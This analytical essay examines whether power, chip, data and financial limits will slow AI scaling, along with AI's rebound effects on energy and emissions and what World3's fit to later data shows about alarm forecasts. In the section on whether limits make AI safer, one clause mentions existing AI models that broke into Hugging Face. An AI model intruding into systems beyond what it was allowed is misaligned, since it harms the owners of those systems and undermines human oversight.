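| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delay between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

In "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

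Several of its assumptions have held up well. It assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would be 44 per cent more powerful than the previous year's. Together these imply that the computing power added each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually, and the actual figure has been about 2.5. It also assumed that the power capacity of American AI data centres would grow by about 47 per cent a year. Worldwide, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025.

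Single sites have grown faster than the study projected. It described campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts as likely by 2030, but one that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana already has about 1.1 gigawatts. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5 gigawatts within two years.

The study seems to overestimate how much of this power a single training run could use. It assumed that the leading company might devote 80 per cent of its AI capacity to its largest run. Epoch AI later found that the industry divided its AI power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. Using a third instead of 80 per cent lowers the study's central estimate of the power available for one run in 2030 from 8 gigawatts to about 3.3.

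The study also did not determine whether companies would pay for such large training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, still judged the growth feasible but listed a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### The ecological economists' case

In *Dear AI, It Never Wasn't an "Intelligence Economy"*, a satirical letter to AI, Brian Czech predicts that matter, energy, labour and capital will "peter out" as AI consumes them. Czech heads CASSE, which advocates a steady-state economy. He writes that economists hoped an information economy would use less of nature, but AI takes up "ridiculous amounts of land, energy, and water". He does not estimate when these resources will run out.

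The economist Herman Daly made the underlying argument more carefully in academic work from the 1970s onwards. He held that machines and natural resources mostly complement each other and can rarely be substituted. Once fish are scarce, more boats don't bring in a larger catch, and more chips likewise can't make up for a shortage of electricity.

Critics reply that such arguments underestimate how much people adapt to scarcity. Developers who can't get a grid connection use gas turbines and batteries instead. Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute, and high prices lead manufacturers to build more memory factories. When OpenAI and others ran short of chips, their researchers found ways to improve models that took less compute than larger runs of *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls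 the result a pause in the growth of these runs, not an end to it.

Forecasts of when a resource will run short also have a poor record. Hagens admits that in 2020 he was 90 per cent confident that world crude oil production had peaked permanently in November 2018, but production set a new record in late 2025.

The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 14 per cent a year until 2030, when they will use 3 per cent of the world's electricity. If that growth continued while the world's supply grew by 3 per cent a year, data centres would need all the world's electricity by the early 2060s. Growth at that rate must therefore end within decades, but this arithmetic can't show that it will end soon enough to affect the risks of the next few years.

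### Building for demand that may not arrive

A financial limit can also cause overshoot. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that companies have to reserve much of their computing capacity years before they know how much customers will use. If demand grows more slowly than expected, they still receive the capacity they reserved.

Suppose demand is now 100, a company expects it to double every year, and new capacity takes two years to build. The company orders enough for 400. If demand grows by only 50 per cent a year, it reaches 225, and 44 per cent of the capacity is idle. With a delay of one year, only 25 per cent would be. If the company expects demand to be multiplied by g each year but it is multiplied by a, the idle share after d years is

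1 − (a/g)^d.

Demand grew by half every year in this example, so even a booming market can end up with too much capacity.

Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely can't cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). That is about 11 years of revenue at its April-to-June rate. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements comes to as much as $807 billion over the coming decade.

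Amazon and Google also fund some of the demand for their own computing power, because they invest in Anthropic and it buys computing power from them. But much of the demand comes from outside these companies, since nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic.

For now there is too little computing capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A glut could still follow. In the beer game, players ordered the most when they were short of beer, and the surplus arrived weeks later. Buyers who fear a chip shortage may likewise reserve more than they need.

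Investors have become nervous. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in one day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A loss of confidence could stop the growth before any physical shortage does, because much of the construction now depends on borrowing.

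### Would limits make AI safer?

Physical and financial limits could slow AI before it becomes dangerous. Even limits that only delay growth would help. If capability doubles every four months, safeguards that are 12 months out of date must handle models eight times as capable as those they were designed for, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months. This benefit depends on developers and governments using the extra time to improve their safeguards.

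Limits could also arrive too late. If the present trend in compute lasts until 2029, METR's time horizons could double another four to eight times by then. A shortage of new compute would not remove existing models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, and installed chips could run more copies of them as software improves. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

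A financial crash would probably slow the race and delay larger models, but companies short of money might cut safety research first, and bankrupt ones might sell their chips cheaply to less careful buyers. The danger may be greater before a crash, since a company that owes fixed payments for compute has a reason to keep earning money from its models. From July to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, or about $110 million a day, according to Epoch AI. Such commitments make a long pause expensive, but Anthropic still delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

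More than one of these outcomes could occur, for example if a dangerous model appeared shortly before a crash. They would leave different evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Limits slow AI before it is dangerous | Compute and capability both slow down while the best models still fail tests of dangerous abilities |
| Limits come too late | Models pass those tests while compute is still growing, or capability keeps rising after compute slows |
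| Financial overshoot | Chips stand idle, rental prices fall and companies cancel orders |

Spending figures alone can't distinguish a shortage of AI capacity from a surplus, because investment falls in both cases. In October Microsoft lowered its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because, it said, suppliers had delivered capacity late, though the cut could look like weakening demand. The price of renting AI chips is a better guide, since it should rise in a shortage and fall in a surplus.

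## Efficiency, rebound and AI's effect on ecological overshoot

When electricity and chips are scarce, companies have a strong reason to get more AI out of each. But efficiency also makes AI cheaper, and people use more of something when its price falls. AI can also lower costs in other industries, such as oil drilling and mining. If the extra consumption outweighs the savings, AI will worsen *ecological overshoot*, in which people use nature faster than it can regenerate.

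### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The *rebound effect* is the part of an efficiency saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use. If more efficient engines are expected to save 100 tonnes of coal but save only 70, the rebound is 30 per cent.

Direct rebound is extra use of the same service, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car drives further. Indirect rebound occurs when the owner spends the petrol savings on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Economy-wide rebound includes the wider changes that follow when a service gets cheaper, such as new industries and faster growth.

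If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, greater efficiency increases total consumption. This is the *Jevons paradox*, which some economists call backfire. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when steam engines were becoming more efficient and Britain was burning more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his remark that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons and several later economists thought a rebound this strong was inevitable, while others have denied that it happens.

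### When efficiency increases consumption

In the simplest case, the result depends only on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency, the amount of service per unit of energy, rises by a factor g, and the price of the service falls in step, to 1/g of what it was. The *price elasticity of demand*, e, is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e is constant, demand rises by a factor of g^e. Each unit of service now takes 1/g as much energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of

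g^e / g = g^(e − 1).

For a doubling of efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity | Use of the service | Energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

The Jevons paradox therefore requires an elasticity above 1.

The price falls in proportion to an efficiency improvement only if the improvement reduces the whole cost. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running an AI model, and better cooling halves the electricity needed per answer. The price falls by only 5 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, demand rises by about 8 per cent and electricity use falls by 46 per cent. A better algorithm saves chips as well as electricity and so lowers nearly the whole cost, which makes it more likely than better cooling to lead to the paradox.

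### AI prices and the demand for tokens

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Energy use per request has fallen too. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's claim that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps took 33 times less energy than a year earlier. But the median doesn't show how energy use changed for the longest requests, which can take far more energy than a typical one.

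Many customers used the savings to move to better models, so the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. If prices roughly reflect the computing power used per token, the average token required about as much computing power at the end of the year as at the beginning.

To measure the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open-source model at different prices. A price 1 per cent lower was associated with about 1.11 per cent more use. That is just above the Jevons paradox threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.22 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. A cruder comparison that didn't adjust for differences in quality between models gave an elasticity of 0.55.

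Small differences in elasticity greatly change energy use when prices fall this far. If efficiency alone had caused the thousandfold fall, energy use would have roughly doubled at an elasticity of 1.11, but dropped to about 4 per cent of its original level at 0.55.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than 1.11. When one provider cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other providers of the same model, so they add nothing to total use. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore consider the Jevons paradox unlikely in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, since companies need time to find new uses for cheap AI. Their method also holds the model fixed, so it doesn't count any extra computing that customers buy when they switch to a better one.

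*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found that overall demand responds little to price. It reports some evidence of the paradox in very cheap models, which people used for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But lower prices increase token use whenever demand responds to price at all, and the paradox requires an increase in the energy or computing power used to process those tokens.

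Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could increase the elasticity. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became another ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. If this is right, demand could keep growing even after everyone who wants AI has it.

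### Why rising use does not prove the paradox

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) gives Nvidia's sales as an example of direct rebound. The company shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. But demand also grew because models improved, more people heard of them and investors paid for expansion. Showing that efficiency increased consumption requires an estimate of what consumption would have been without the efficiency gains.

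Epoch AI's figures for the year to November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. If companies used all this capacity and prices fell in step with efficiency, the same figures fit three different histories:

| Elasticity | Growth in computing without the efficiency gain | Effect of the efficiency gain |
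|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5-fold | Less computing |
| 1 | 2.6-fold | None |
| 1.5 | 2.0-fold | More computing |

These calculations assume that companies can buy as much computing as their customers will pay for. During a shortage, companies run every chip they can get, so an efficiency gain lets the same chips serve more customers but doesn't reduce electricity use until supply catches up.

Efficiency gains have offset most of the growth in demand before. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that computing in data centres increased 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6 per cent. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of runaway electricity use made during the dot-com boom proved wrong, but warn that AI may not follow the same course. Data centres' electricity use is now rising much faster than it did in the 2010s.

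### Rebound outside the data centre

Luccioni and colleagues mainly argue that both sides of the debate focus too much on AI's own energy and water use. AI also changes what people buy and how they spend their time. For example, a delivery company might use AI to cut each van's fuel use, but faster delivery could lead customers to order more often, so the vans drive further in total. New AI features can also give people a reason to replace a phone that still works.

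Some of these indirect effects are good for the environment. Long-term contracts to buy renewable power make wind and solar farms less risky to build, and in 2020 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30 per cent of companies' contracts of this kind. Google's data on Maps users suggest that AI-assisted navigation reduces emissions by 3.4 per cent on average. A full account would have to subtract the emissions from any extra trips people make because driving has become quicker.

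The paper doesn't estimate AI's total rebound. It also cautions that the Jevons paradox explains less when a technology affects many industries at once, because efficiency, growth and habits influence one another. Its examples show what researchers should measure, but they don't establish that AI's total effect is harmful.

### Cheaper oil and minerals

In a later conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger told Hagens that AI can reduce environmental damage, for instance by finding leaks in gas pipelines. But he said one of its major uses is to make oil cheaper to find and extract. AI can interpret seismic recordings to locate deposits, and he claimed that 92 per cent of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies. He gave no source for that figure, and the share of companies with contracts doesn't show how much AI lowers their costs.

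Lower costs make marginal wells and mines profitable. If oil sells for $60 a barrel, a well that produces it for $65 isn't worth drilling. If AI cuts that cost by 10 per cent, to $58.50, the well makes money. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) makes a similar point about deep-sea mining, where AI could lower costs and lead to more discoveries, and argues that cheaper oil and gas could slow the move away from fossil fuels.

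World oil consumption rises by less than the output of the new wells, because the extra oil lowers the price and makes other wells unprofitable. If AI cut costs by 10 per cent throughout the industry, and supply and demand both had an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by about 2.7 per cent.

In the best-known case, reported by Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft employees estimated that a deal with ExxonMobil to expand production by 50,000 barrels a day could add as much as 640 per cent more carbon than Microsoft planned to remove that year. The same correction applies here, because the estimate includes all the carbon in the extra oil, although some of that oil would replace oil from elsewhere. Still, Microsoft's emissions accounts left out all of this carbon.

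### Warming from AI and from growth

Faster economic growth could matter more than any single industry. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes how Jennifer Turliuk and John Sterman, who also ran the beer game study, compared AI's own emissions with those from the growth it might cause. They used En-ROADS, a climate simulator that Sterman helped develop.

AI and data centres produce roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy. En-ROADS projects that their emissions will add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, which assumes a large increase in those emissions. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.1°C corresponds to an average of about 3 billion tonnes a year until 2100, about 15 times what AI and data centres emit today.

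In another scenario, AI eventually makes the world economy 25 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. Producing the additional goods and services takes energy, which raises projected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. This indirect effect is about three times the direct one. Improving AI's own efficiency even faster makes almost no difference to warming in the simulator.

The result depends on the assumed 25 per cent. Sterman and Turliuk consider it modest compared with some forecasts, but if AI adds much less to growth, its indirect effect will shrink accordingly. The result also depends on how clean the economy becomes, because the same growth would cause little warming in a world that ran almost entirely on wind, solar and nuclear power.

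### How much could AI save?

Emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If AI increases output by 25 per cent, it has to cut emissions per unit by 20 per cent to keep the total unchanged, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

Published estimates of the possible savings are smaller. The IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2035. Nicholas Stern and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 6 to 10 per cent of current global greenhouse gas emissions. Savings of 5 to 10 per cent would cancel the emissions from about 5 to 11 per cent of extra output.

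AI's effect on output will probably also be well below 25 per cent in 2035, so AI could reduce emissions at first and increase them later. The estimates describe what is possible if companies and governments adopt the applications widely, and neither includes an unexpected breakthrough, such as cheap fusion power.

Sterman and Turliuk doubt that breakthroughs would arrive in time. A new technology has to get from the laboratory to pilot projects, then find investors, local acceptance and suppliers. Even a technology that spread quickly might achieve less than people expect. When Sterman halved the cost of new nuclear plants in the simulator, nuclear power grew rapidly, but it displaced wind and solar as well as coal and gas, so warming hardly changed. Late emissions cuts also can't undo all the earlier damage, since sea levels won't fall when emissions do.

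### Data centres in World3

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added AI to the 2004 version of World3 in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*. They had planned a whole AI sector but lacked the data, so they extended the existing pollution sector.

In this version of World3, the world spends a share of its industrial output on AI. The model multiplies this spending by two coefficients, one for carbon emissions and one for toxic electronic waste, and converts the result into World3's pollution units. Both coefficients fall over time as computing becomes more efficient and recycling improves, but not below a fixed minimum. The model adds this pollution to the flows from industry and farming that feed the stock of long-lived pollution, and leaves the rest of World3 unchanged.

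They ran the model from 1900 to 2100 with and without the AI variables, using the standard run for comparison. The table shows how far the run with AI exceeds the standard run in pollution and in humanity's *ecological footprint*, the land needed for crops, for cities and industry, and for absorbing pollution.

| Year | Stock of pollution | Ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | 0.0% |
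| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

With AI, pollution peaks later than in the standard run and only 4 per cent higher. It then falls more slowly, so by 2100 it is 45 per cent higher than in the standard run, though both levels are well below their peaks. In 2100, the footprint in the run with AI is still slightly above what the Earth can regenerate.

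Guliyeva and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a prediction. They derived some of the coefficients from industry totals, and any of them could change tenfold as better evidence appears. They left out AI's effects on productivity, land use and resources, any of which might matter more than pollution. World3 also can't show local problems, such as a water shortage around a cluster of data centres.

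A more basic limitation is that the new variables can only add pollution, so the model was bound to show more of it. The experiment shows that World3 can include AI, but it is not independent evidence that AI worsens overshoot. The model may also count some pollution twice, because it keeps all of the original industrial flow, which should already cover chip factories.

The version also leaves out faster economic growth from AI, the largest effect in Sterman and Turliuk's work. Guliyeva and colleagues propose a separate AI sector that would feed back into industrial output, along with scenarios for rebound and for strict limits on energy use. In World3, faster growth would also use up resources sooner, so such a model could change the timing of the collapse as well as the amount of pollution.

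### Systemic risks and carbon prices

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), published in December by the German Informatics Society, covers harms that arise mainly from AI's place in the economy and infrastructure, not from its own use of resources. It traces these harms through three levels: conditions, mechanisms and impacts. Conditions such as concentrated power, weak regulation and secrecy allow mechanisms such as rebound and *path dependence*, in which early choices make later changes harder. The resulting impacts include depleted resources, toxic waste and the loss of local knowledge.

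The assessment is based on a literature review and six interviews, two for each of its three case studies: farming, oil and gas, and waste. Schön and colleagues say the cases illustrate their framework but can't show how common the harms are. They recommend that developers assess a model's environmental effects, including indirect ones, before releasing it or deploying it on a large scale, and that independent bodies check the results.

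Such an assessment could uncover a contract to expand oil production. It would help much less with economy-wide rebound, because no developer can predict what millions of people will buy with the money a model saves them. A carbon price doesn't require that prediction, since it makes emissions more expensive whatever causes them. In the simple case above, a tax that kept the price of the service constant would prevent demand from rising, and doubling efficiency would halve energy use at any elasticity. A binding cap on emissions would also prevent the growth effect from increasing emissions, because extra demand from AI would raise the price of permits instead. Sterman and Turliuk also recommend carbon pricing, but most of the world's emissions are still not covered by such a cap.

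## World3's fit to later data as evidence that an alarm can be right

Sceptics often compare people who warn about AI with people who predicted earlier disasters that never came. One reply is that critics mocked *The Limits to Growth* for decades, yet world data have stayed close to several of its curves. How much this proves depends on which parts of the curves the data can test, and so far they have mainly tested the growth phase.

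### Forty years of data against the 1972 runs

The first full comparison came from Australia's national science agency. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original runs: the standard run, a run with technical improvements in every sector, and the stabilized world. The table shows the percentage by which each run was above or below the data in 2000.

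| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run fit the data best, though partly by luck. Its birth rate was 15 per cent too high and its death rate 40 per cent too high, and the two errors cancelled out in the population figure. The other two runs fit poorly mainly because they assumed technologies and policies that the world never adopted on that scale. Turner acknowledged that the comparison tested the scenarios as much as the model.

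Six years later, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run matched them most closely. Turner reported that in this run's collapse, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and the population shrinks by half a billion per decade from about 2030. His industrial data ended in 2007, before the financial crisis, and he asked whether the crisis might be an early sign of the collapse.

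World3's standard run got the growth roughly right but the date of the steep industrial decline wrong. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) found that industrial growth had slowed but had not yet reached a turning point. It also pointed to a rise in the world's death rate in 2020 and a decline in human development after 2019, but both coincided with COVID-19 and later reversed. The modellers had always said that the dates were unreliable, which is a fair defence of *The Limits to Growth* but leaves the predicted decline unconfirmed.

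### Herrington's four scenarios

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared the 2004 version of World3 with the data available in 2019 on ten variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food per person, industrial output per person, services per person, nonrenewable resources, pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. She used proxies for some of them, such as carbon dioxide in the air and plastic production for pollution.

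She applied three measures of fit:

- the gap between model and data at the latest date, which should be at most 20 per cent;
- the gap between their changes over the last five years, which should be at most 50 per cent;
- the typical gap since 1990, as a share of the average observed value, which should be at most 20 per cent.

The last column of the next table shows the number of variables for which each scenario came closest to the data. Scenarios could tie, and for two variables no scenario qualified as closest.

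| Scenario | Assumptions | How growth ends | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline as technology becomes expensive | 7 |
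| Stabilized world | The same technology and new social priorities | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

Growth stops within a decade or so in both of the scenarios closest to the data, but only the one with doubled resources and ordinary technology ends in collapse. The data could not distinguish between the two. The figures below, from the manuscript Herrington submitted to the journal, show the percentage gap between each scenario and the latest data.

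| | Business as usual | Business as usual 2 | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Death rate | +12 | +5 | +3 | +9 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | +15 | +19 | +18 | +13 |

The two closest scenarios differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the ten variables. Herrington, then named Branderhorst, warned in her 2020 Harvard thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, that a few more years of data could nullify or even reverse the ranking.

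The close match in levels is also less impressive than it looks. The modellers had last recalibrated World3 to data from around 1990. Where units differed, Herrington scaled the data to match the model in that year, or in 2000 for human welfare. A slowly changing quantity can't move far from its starting point in 15 or 20 years.

The recent changes fit much worse. Her figures imply that food per person was already falling in all four scenarios, while the actual supply was still rising.

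Herrington nevertheless wrote in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately over several decades. She was more careful in her later summary, the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today*, where she called the fit close "for now" because the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020.

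### Recalibrating the model

Researchers can also adjust World3 to fit the data better and then see what it projects. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt, using data from 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, the adjusted model indicated that society had invested more in pollution control, food production and services than the doubled-resources scenario assumed. But the team did not run the model into the future to see whether it still projected a collapse.

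Nebel and colleagues did. They let a computer vary 35 of the model's parameters, one after another, and keep each change that brought the model closer to about 50 years of data. These are some of the largest or most important changes:

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
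| Time needed to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Nonrenewable resources in 1900 (trillion units) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The overall error fell by 18 per cent compared with business as usual. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion. Food peaks higher and a few years later than before, and population also begins to fall a few years later. Industrial output peaks higher but slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, and the paper contradicts itself on whether that peak is higher or lower.

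Some of the new values are hard to believe. A labour force can't include 102 per cent of the working-age population unless many children or pensioners work. The largest change may not be real either, since the original World3 gave industrial capital a lifetime of 14 years, not two. The fit also got worse for some variables, including human welfare, whose error doubled.

The size of the resource stock largely determines when the model collapses, but the data did not identify a single value for it. When the team started the search from a different estimate of the stock, they got a different final estimate. The model collapsed in all of these versions, which shows that the result is stable within World3, but not that World3 has the right structure.

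*A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), a guest post on a newsletter, reproduced the recalibrated run, which showed a slump in industry by 2025 at the latest. No such slump had happened. Warm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data, so he raised the resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, which made the model's industrial output match world vehicle production. In his version, industry is at its peak now. But he admits that vehicle production could fit any of three resource values, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028.

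Revising an estimate to fit new data is normal. But if researchers raise the resource estimate whenever the predicted decline fails to arrive, no missed date can count against the model. For a fair test, they would fix the estimate now and state which industrial figures for 2028 would show that the model was wrong.

### Two curves that agree for fifty years

A good fit to the rising part of a curve says little about the turn. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 1,000:

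A(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−0.05t)).

A second curve multiplies the first by a factor that stays close to 1 for fifty years and then drops towards zero:

B(t) = A(t) / (1 + e^((t − 70)/5)).

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, levelling off | 100 | 155 | 232 | 332 | 451 | 575 | 691 | 786 | 858 |
| B, collapse | 100 | 155 | 232 | 332 | 450 | 565 | 608 | 393 | 102 |

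Suppose the world is following A, and somebody tests B against it in year 50. With data from every tenth year, the typical gap between them is about 1.4 per cent of the average value, far below Herrington's limit of 20 per cent. The tester could truthfully report that a model of collapse had closely matched the data for 50 years. Thirty years later, the actual value would be more than eight times what the model had projected.

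Evidence favours one theory over another only if the two predict different evidence. If somebody thought collapse had a 30 per cent chance and both curves predicted the first fifty years equally well, the chance would still be 30 per cent after a perfect fit. The fit would count only against a third theory that had predicted something else, such as growth stopping in 1980.

World3 has the same problem because the mechanisms behind its collapses have barely started to operate. In the model, extracting resources takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. When only a quarter is left, it takes 60 per cent. By Turner's estimates, between 76 and 91 per cent of the world's energy resources remained in 2000. His measure of pollution had reached 2.7 times its 1970 level by then, but in the model pollution must reach 40 times that level to cut life expectancy by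 10 per cent. The model could therefore fit fifty years of growth well even if its assumptions about the effects of depletion and pollution were badly wrong.

Nebel and colleagues accept much of this. Like the original modellers, they consider the model valid only for the growth phase, or "the rising edge", which is a reason to distrust the shape of the decline it projects. Its untested assumptions about scarcity and pollution also give reason to doubt whether and when the decline begins.

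### Prices, technology and parameters

Some criticism of *The Limits to Growth* was false. Three economists wrote in the New York Times in 1972 that every simulation ended in collapse, and later critics claimed the book had predicted that many resources would run out by 1990, or that a general collapse would come by 2000. But the book's stabilized runs don't collapse, and in every scenario the world economy is still growing in 2000. Anyone could have corrected these errors by reading the book, without waiting for decades of data.

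Other critics raised objections that the later data don't resolve. William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier model, World2, in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He objected that Forrester had not derived his equations from evidence and had left out technical progress. In 1992, Nordhaus estimated that scarce land and resources would slow economic growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

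Turner replies that Nordhaus judged single equations without considering how the rest of the model affects them. This objection to his method is reasonable, since an equation that looks odd alone may give sensible results inside a feedback loop. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the equations that govern the decline.

*Models of Doom*, a 1973 analysis by a group at the University of Sussex, found that the collapses could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving in every sector. Herrington answers that such critics ignored the runs that made very optimistic assumptions about technology, which also end in decline unless social priorities change.

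The disagreement is about whether technology keeps improving. Most of the technical measures in the 1972 runs were one-time improvements, such as cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, growth cancels that cut in 35 years. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4 per cent every year, total pollution never rises. The 2004 version of World3 lets technology improve by up to 4 per cent a year, but with delays and rising costs, and those costs eventually stop growth.

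History gives each side some support. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output have fallen for decades, as the Sussex group would expect, but output has grown faster, so total emissions have risen.

Economists also complained that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Turner replies that the modellers built such responses into the curves, which they based on how the economy had behaved when resources were scarce or abundant. That works only if future responses resemble past ones. Herrington adds that Robert Solow, one of these critics, expected scarcity to create public demand for higher taxes on resources, but fossil fuels still receive subsidies worth 6.5 per cent of world output. Most of that figure is damage that users don't pay for, not money from governments. The economists' objection is therefore stronger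 for copper than for the atmosphere, which nobody owns or sells.

Another dispute is over how sensitive World3 is to its parameters. In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three parameters in the industrial sector by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards and got very different curves. When Turner repeated the experiment, the collapse was delayed but still happened. He argued that the parameters can't vary freely, because they have to reproduce population, food, industry and the other variables at once. Nebel and colleagues' later recalibration weakens this argument, because it changed several parameters by very large amounts and improved the fit.

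### From World3 to warnings about AI

Butterick and a reader of Sinick's LessWrong notes both compare AI with *The Limits to Growth*. They argue that ridicule is no evidence against warnings about AI, because experts ridiculed the book and later data tracked it.

A modest version of the conclusion, that ridicule doesn't prove a warning wrong, is sound because people often reject claims they haven't examined, as Sinick at first did with *The Limits to Growth*. Many critics got the book wrong, which is enough to support this conclusion whether or not World3 was right.

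One example cannot show that ridicule is no evidence against a warning. Suppose people issue 100 warnings, of which 10 are right, and critics ridicule 5 of the 10 correct warnings and 72 of the 90 false ones. About 6 per cent of the 77 ridiculed warnings are right, compared with about 22 per cent of the other 23. A warning these critics ridicule is therefore less likely to be right, even though they ridicule half of the correct ones. How strong this evidence is in the case of AI depends on who the critics are and whether they engage with the arguments.

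No data have confirmed the collapse that World3 projects, so the model can't support the strong conclusion that AI warnings are probably right because an earlier ridiculed warning was. Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) illustrates how easily readers overlook this. Despite its title, the article describes the recalibration by Nebel and colleagues, which projects a collapse but can't show that one has happened.

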